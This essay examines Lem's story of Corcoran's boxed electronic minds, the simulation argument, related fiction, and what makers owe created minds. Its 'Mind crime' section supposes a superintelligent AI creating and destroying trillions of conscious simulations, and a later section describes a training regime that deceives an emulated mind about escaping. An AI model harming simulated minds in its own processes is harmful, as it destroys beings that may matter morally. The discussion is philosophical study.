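Suppose that Corcoran is in a box and that his world comes from a drum like the one he built. When he looks at his shelves, he receives a recording of the look of cast iron, the cold of the lids and the faint hum. The tape holds only how an electronic brain looks, feels and sounds, but an actual electronic brain has to run. If recordings have no minds, there is no red-haired girl in the first box, and Tichy has no mind either, because he is also a recording.

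A chain made of drums therefore has only two links, a maker who isn't in a box and the boxes he has made, so it can't go on forever. Corcoran suspected his own world partly because he had deceived a dozen minds in this way, but if he lives on a drum, he has never deceived anyone and loses that evidence. He could still be in a box, but he can't consistently believe both that his boxes are conscious and that his own world is a bare drum.

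The chain can continue if the worlds are computed. A machine that worked out what every part of Corcoran's electronic brains did next would be running those brains, and they might then be conscious. Bostrom has this kind of world in mind, and he has defended the idea that simulated people could run ancestor simulations of their own against another critic, the philosopher Anthony Brueckner. A maker with only drums could use a cruder method: whenever Corcoran finished a box, the maker could put a real one on his own shelf and wire it up. Corcoran and his creatures would then be side by side in the same room, on different levels only in what they believed.

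Simulated worlds that contain computers need a lot of computing power, because the machine at the top has to do the work for every level below it. Greene (2018), as summarised by Bostrom, argues that we should therefore not create ancestor simulations, since whoever runs our world might shut it down to stop the levels from multiplying. A later paper, *The simulation argument reconsidered*, infers that advanced civilisations won't create them. Bostrom answers that the restraint would have to be almost universal, since a few exceptions could still produce most of the people like us. Corcoran would be an exception, because he has built the boxes even though he suspects that he is in somebody's laboratory himself.

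A longer chain might at least make it more likely that he is in a box. In the comments under Weatherson's post, John Quiggin imagines N levels, in which each level's creatures have slightly coarser experiences than their makers and can't tell. Someone who doesn't know which level he is on has only a 1 in N chance of being at the top. Weatherson replies that people who really see tables and chairs have a different kind of evidence from simulated people, however many levels there are.

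Quiggin's figure also treats the levels as equal, which is reasonable only if each contains as many minds as the one above. If people at every level built boxes at Corcoran's rate, fourteen for every three billion minds, the chance of being in a box would be 1 in 214 million, even if the levels below the top went on forever.

### Earlier and later stories

According to the *New York Times* review on Lem.pl, the theme of life as a dream is as old as European literature, and reworking traditional material is typical of Lem. Artificial worlds run by engineers had also appeared in science fiction before his story. In Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), advertisers test campaigns on the inhabitants of a scale-model town, one of whom notices that every day is the fifteenth of June. Philip K. Dick's *Time Out of Joint* (1959) is about a man who doesn't know that his town has been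 staged around him.

Daniel F. Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* came out in 1964, three years after Lem's story. In it, scientists simulate a whole city on a computer for market research, and the simulated citizens are conscious. One of the scientists, Douglas Hall, gradually realises that his own world is a simulation too. Galouye's chain has at least three levels. It avoids the problem with the drum because his machine computes a city. Rainer Werner Fassbinder filmed the novel for German television in 1973 as *Welt am Draht* ("World on a Wire").

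The resemblance between Lem's story and Galouye's novel is not evidence that Galouye knew the story. Bostrom's web page lists fiction about simulated worlds, including *Simulacron-3*, Fassbinder's film, *The Matrix* and "many stories by Philip K. Dick", but nothing by Lem. Bostrom says that the list is far from complete, so the omission doesn't prove that he hadn't read Lem. There is no known citation of the story by Bostrom, Chalmers or any writer on AI. The clearest connection is the philosophers' influence on Lem's readers. Lipski, for example, applied Chalmers's ideas to the boxes in 2025.

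## What the maker owes the minds he has made

If the boxes are conscious, the visitors who protested at Corcoran's cruelty had a point. He has made a girl whose love affair will ruin her, a scientist who will go blind and a priest in despair, and he could change the tapes whenever he liked. Tichy defended Corcoran by arguing that he supplies only the raw material for their feelings, as the world does for ours.

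### Raw material

Tichy is right that the girl's love belongs to her and not to the drum, but that doesn't clear Corcoran of responsibility for what she feels. A torturer also supplies only impulses, and he is still responsible for his victim's pain.

The comparison with the world does little to excuse Corcoran either. If nobody arranged the stars, nobody is responsible for what Tichy feels when he looks up at them, but Corcoran did arrange the drum. If somebody did arrange the stars, Tichy is assuming that they did nothing wrong, which people have disputed for more than two thousand years.

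The way the machine works gives Corcoran a better defence. He stocks the drum with tapes, but each box finds its own way among them, so he can say that he didn't plan its life. How far this excuses him depends on what he put in the drum, and the tapes include convulsions of illness and a shipwreck as well as the taste of pears. He also designed the minds themselves. He says that he created the beautiful woman and her body with the help of his "destinogram". Lem doesn't explain the word, but it sounds like the plan of a life. The scar on her shoulder blade was presumably part of that plan, whether she lived through a stabbing or began life with the scar.

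Corcoran made the scientist's eyes, so he can't escape the charge of cruelty as an oculist can when she tells a patient that he will go blind. He also designed the girl's character and assembled her tapes, so he is responsible for her ruin whichever of the two causes it. He insists that nothing is fixed, but that shows at most that he hasn't written her story line by line.

Corcoran could still argue that he has done the girl no harm. A girl with a more cautious character would have been a different girl, and this one may have a life worth living despite her ruin. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is hard to say how a choice can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and is glad to be alive. This is a serious reply, but it covers only the choices that settle who exists. The girl's mind is in her box and the young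 man is on the drum, so Corcoran could have given the same girl a kinder young man. The scientist's eyes are marks on tape too, so the same scientist could have kept his sight.

### A god who gave up miracles

The madman also has a theory about his maker. He believes in a God who worked miracles while still naive, then learned from his own creation that he must not interfere, change anything or even exist. People can trust a god only while nobody calls on him, because a god who answers shows how fragile and helpless he is.

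Corcoran has practical reasons to agree. To answer a prayer, he would have to stop the selector or push a pickup across by hand. The box would then feel the kind of jolt that the madman collects, and a few such miracles might produce several more madmen.

In *Vacio Perfecto*, the Spanish edition of the collection that contains "Non serviam", Lem has a personoid called ADAN 300 make a stricter version of the argument. ADAN thinks that a miracle violates the autonomy of the created world and is a poor way for a maker to signal that he exists. He argues that a maker who steps in to correct his world reveals that he made it badly, because if the correction is an improvement, he should have made it the rule from the start.

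This is a good argument against miracles, but it implies that the maker should build the better world in the first place, not that he should do nothing. Corcoran also has an option that neither ADAN nor the madman's God considers. He could open the drum at night and replace a tape that no pickup has reached yet. Nobody inside would see a miracle, because whatever is on the next tape is what happens next. If he took out the shipwreck, the ship would come home in the boxes' world.

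The traditional argument for leaving people alone is based on the value of freedom. It is a reply to the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God would permit suffering. In the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's version, a world with free creatures is better than one without them, but even an all-powerful God may be unable to make free creatures who never do wrong, because they would not be free if he controlled what they did. J. L. Mackie had already asked, in "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955), why God could not have made people who always freely choose the good.

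Corcoran would find it hard to answer Mackie's argument that God could have made free beings who always choose good. The boxes are free only in the sense that they act from their own characters, and Corcoran chose those characters, so a box he made kind would be just as free as one he made cruel. Plantinga's reply to Mackie would not help Corcoran, because it requires a kind of freedom that no maker can determine by designing a character.

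A believer explaining why God lets a man betray a girl can point to the man's freedom, but the young man under the window is a recording on the drum and has none. As far as Corcoran tells us, the boxes meet only recordings. A box that commits murder therefore kills nobody, unless the people on the tapes have minds after all. When someone on the tapes hurts a box, no one inside that world had a choice about it, and only Corcoran could have prevented it. The scientist's blindness doesn't protect anyone's freedom either.

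Corcoran still has some reason for restraint. He can't know that a girl he saves from one young man won't meet a worse one, and if he removed every tape that might end unhappily, her choices would make little difference to her life. These are reasons not to manage her life, but they hardly justify letting the scientist go blind.

Tichy begins by defending Corcoran and ends up closer to the visitors. In his last speech, Tichy says that Corcoran will never give in to the temptation to rescue someone, because he wants to be God, and the only divinity we know of is silent consent to everything people do, including every crime. Corcoran's greatest reward comes when each generation of boxes rebels and sensibly concludes that he doesn't exist; then he smiles and goes out, locking the doors behind him.

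All this is Tichy's guess, and Corcoran never admits to being tempted. But Lem seems to have had some sympathy with the complaint. In *Lem*, Rothfork quotes an interview in which Lem calls himself an atheist "for moral reasons". Lem thought we would know a creator by his creation, and the world seemed to him painfully put together.

### A kingdom three feet long

In *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, a comic fable from *The Cyberiad* (1965), Lem writes about a maker who denies that his creatures suffer, which Corcoran never does. Trurl, a robot engineer, meets Excelsius, a tyrant whose subjects have exiled him to an asteroid. Trurl won't give Excelsius his subjects back. Instead he builds him a new kingdom in a box three feet by two by two and a half, with a glass lid and knobs for issuing decrees. A year inside the box takes hardly a minute outside. Trurl goes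 home pleased with himself, but his friend Klapaucius is appalled.

Trurl says the kingdom he built is only a model, a hundred million times smaller than a real civilisation. Klapaucius asks how he knows there isn't another civilisation a hundred million times larger than theirs, and whether that would make theirs a model. Trurl says the births and beheadings are just electrons moving as he arranged them. Klapaucius answers that Trurl's own thoughts are electrons too.

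He then describes a series of dolls, starting with a wooden idol that torture cannot harm. The next sculptor puts a recording in the doll's belly so that it groans, another makes one that begs for mercy, and later dolls bleed and fear death. Once the imitation is perfect, Klapaucius says, the suffering is real, because "a sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer". He challenges Trurl to prove that the suffering in his box is only an imitation. Trurl can't, and he admits that he designed the box so that nobody could, because Excelsius would have lost interest in ruling his subjects if he had been able to discover that they were puppets.

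Klapaucius's rule about behaviour gives strange results in Corcoran's laboratory. The chests don't sob or fall on their knees, and a visitor hears only a hum from them. The people on the tapes do scream, so if only behaviour mattered, the visitor ought to pity the drum that holds the tapes. Earlier in the quarrel, Klapaucius asks whether the processes in the kingdom organise themselves, which is a better question. Trurl says that they do. The same is presumably true of the brains in Corcoran's boxes, but a scream on tape is only a recording, like the one in the doll's belly.

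The two friends fly back to put things right but don't know how. Trurl starts to say that he will destroy the kingdom but can't get the word out. He suggests an election, but Klapaucius reminds him that he programmed everyone to be a feudal lord or a shiftless vassal. Trurl asks where changing a society ends and tampering with minds begins, and Klapaucius has no answer. Lem spares them the decision, because by the time they arrive, the tiny people have broken out of the box, settled the asteroid and put Excelsius into orbit as its moon. Corcoran's boxes can't rebel like this, since each of them deals with the drum alone.

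### Dobb's electricity bill

Professor Dobb, who runs the personoids' world in "Non serviam", admits that his experiment is wrong. He calls his eavesdropping on the personoids unethical and even infamous. He rejects the excuse made for vivisection, that the subject isn't fully conscious. He thinks experimenters like him bear a double responsibility, because they create their subjects and then confine them to an experiment. He carries on because he believes science sometimes needs such experiments.

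Dobb's experiment has lasted eight years and 300 generations. The computer has room for only a hundred personoids, so his team periodically liquidates the surplus. If every generation filled the machine, some 30,000 personoids have lived in it.

ADAN 300 has no evidence that Dobb exists, but he argues that the personoids would owe a maker nothing even if they had one. To thank their maker for creating them, they would have to assume that existing is better than not existing. ADAN sees no way to prove this, since nobody can do a favour or an injury to someone who doesn't exist. An all-powerful maker could also have made his existence certain. If he chose to leave it in doubt, he can't justly punish anyone for doubting it.

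Dobb finds this unanswerable, at least in his own case. He can speed up the personoids' time, multiply them or wipe them out, but none of these powers entitles him to their gratitude. He could attach an afterlife to the computer and torture the unbelievers in it, but everybody would rightly think him a scoundrel.

Dobb says less about what he owes the personoids than about what they owe him. *Personetics* (2005), a blog post, also reads Lem as clear that the created owe their creator nothing, but more ambivalent about what the creator owes them. When a colleague suggests that Dobb tell the personoids about himself, he refuses because he would feel he was waiting for something in return. The electricity bills come every quarter, and one day his superiors at the university will order him to switch off the machine for good. He intends to delay this for as long as he can, and considers doing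 so a plain duty that deserves no praise.

The duty is hard to reconcile with the liquidations. If it would be wrong to switch off the last hundred personoids, why was it acceptable to remove the others? Dobb could say that each removal made room for a new personoid, but the one removed gained nothing from that. Lem has Dobb agonise over the final shutdown but never has him comment on the liquidations.

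### Mind crime

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "mind crime" for similar wrongs, in which an AI harms morally important beings inside its own processes rather than people in the outside world. To understand human psychology, a superintelligent machine might create trillions of conscious simulations, place them in artificial surroundings, expose them to various stimuli and destroy them once it had learned enough.

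Yudkowsky raised this worry before the book appeared, in *Nonperson Predicates*, a blog post from December 2008. He considers an AI that is only trying to predict the people around it. Its most accurate model of a person might be detailed enough to be a person itself. If the AI tested a great many such models and discarded those that predicted badly, it could kill trillions of people without anyone intending it.

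Yudkowsky wants a test that the AI could apply before running a model. The test may make mistakes in one direction only:

- For anything that is a person, it must return 1.
- For anything that is not a person, it may return 0 or 1.

A result of 0 then guarantees that the model is not a person, while a result of 1 leaves the question open. Such a test doesn't require a full theory of consciousness, since it only has to identify some of the things that clearly lack it. A test that returned 1 for everything, including rocks, would never classify a person as a nonperson, but it would be useless. Yudkowsky says he has no test that is better than trivial.

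Corcoran's laboratory looks much like Bostrom's example, since he too puts conscious minds in artificial surroundings to learn something. He has fourteen victims at most, and nobody in the story sees him destroy one. But he knows they are conscious, or says he does, and he made them that way on purpose, whereas Yudkowsky's AI might not know what it was doing.

Strictly, the boxes are victims of mind crime only if they exist inside a computation, and Lem's description leaves that unclear. It is hard to see why this should matter morally, since a girl whose mind is in a box on a shelf has the same complaint as one whose mind is in a program.

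### Are the people on the tapes victims too?

If the people on the tapes have minds, Corcoran has far more than fourteen victims, since a shipload of passengers might drown every time a pickup crosses the wrong tape.

In his 2003 paper on the simulation argument, Bostrom suggested that a simulator might save effort by fully simulating only a few people and surrounding them with "shadow-people", simulated in just enough detail that the others noticed nothing odd. He wasn't sure how much effort this would save, or even whether it was possible, because something that behaves exactly like a conscious person may have to be one.

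Suppose Yudkowsky's test returns 0 for a fixed recording and 1 for anything else. The smile of the young man under the window gets a 0, because the marks on the tape would be the same whether or not the girl smiled back. On most views of consciousness this is a safe result, since playing a film of a man in pain doesn't cause him any more pain or create anyone else who feels it.

But the young man also answers when she speaks to him. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of a given length. It would talk like a person and, Block argued, be no more intelligent than a toaster. If the drum works like that, the young man is still a recording. If the machine instead saves tape by working out what such a young man would say, the test returns 1. Corcoran can then no longer rule out that the young man is a person,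 though the result doesn't prove that he is.

It also matters how Corcoran made the tapes, which Lem never says. If he hired actors, nobody drowned. If he recorded a real shipwreck, the passengers suffered on the ship, but playing the tape doesn't add to their suffering. But he may have needed a machine to predict how a faithless young man would answer a girl who accuses him. Yudkowsky's worry then applies to the machine's model of the young man, which might have been conscious until Corcoran finished the tape and had no more use for it.

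### Strangers, children and Emma

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015) that people would owe more to conscious machines they had made than to human strangers. We usually haven't caused a stranger's troubles, whereas the maker of a conscious machine is responsible for its existence and much of its character, which puts him in a position like that of a parent or a god.

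They also deny that a creature must accept whatever treatment it gets because it would not otherwise exist. They imagine a couple who have a child, give him a happy life until he is nine and then kill him painlessly, because they would rather spend the money on a boat. The couple can't excuse themselves by saying they would never have had him on other terms, and Corcoran can't use that excuse either, even for the choices that made the girl who she is. He also chose her character and everyone she will ever meet, which no parent does.

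Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, ask what making a conscious machine safe would involve. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, which a company called OpenMind trains to share human values. OpenMind tricks her into believing she has escaped into the real world, erases her memory when she chooses badly and makes her afraid whenever she has the wrong thoughts. One stage of this training takes just under two years, which she experiences as about ten million. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that such a process could easily involve, including deception, brainwashing and the infliction of suffering. They don't think ethical alignment is impossible, but want developers to delay such systems until they have dealt with these problems.

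Corcoran treats his boxes better than OpenMind treats Emma in some respects. He doesn't erase their memories or punish their thoughts, and he doesn't need them to obey him. But OpenMind has a reason for what it does, because Emma could be dangerous. The boxes can move nothing except their own pickups, so they threaten nobody, and Corcoran can't give safety as his reason.

Corcoran's treatment of the madman is the hardest to defend. The madman is heading for the asylum because he has guessed the truth, and the doctors and attendants who will lock him up are Corcoran's recordings. Corcoran could remove those tapes. He could also do what Dobb refuses to do and tell the madman that he is right. Dobb is afraid of seeming to ask for something, but the madman already believes in his maker and would mainly learn that he isn't mad.

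Telling the girl that the young man isn't there might be crueller than saying nothing, but Corcoran could try to give her real company. He admits that a draught can briefly push the wires of two boxes together, which is how the madman explains telepathy. Connecting the wires deliberately might let the girl talk to the scientist, whose box is a few feet along the shelf, though Lem gives no sign that Corcoran has thought of this.

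If Corcoran owes it to the boxes to keep them running, he also needs to find someone to look after them after he dies. He is already old in Savinelli's account, and Lem mentions no arrangements.
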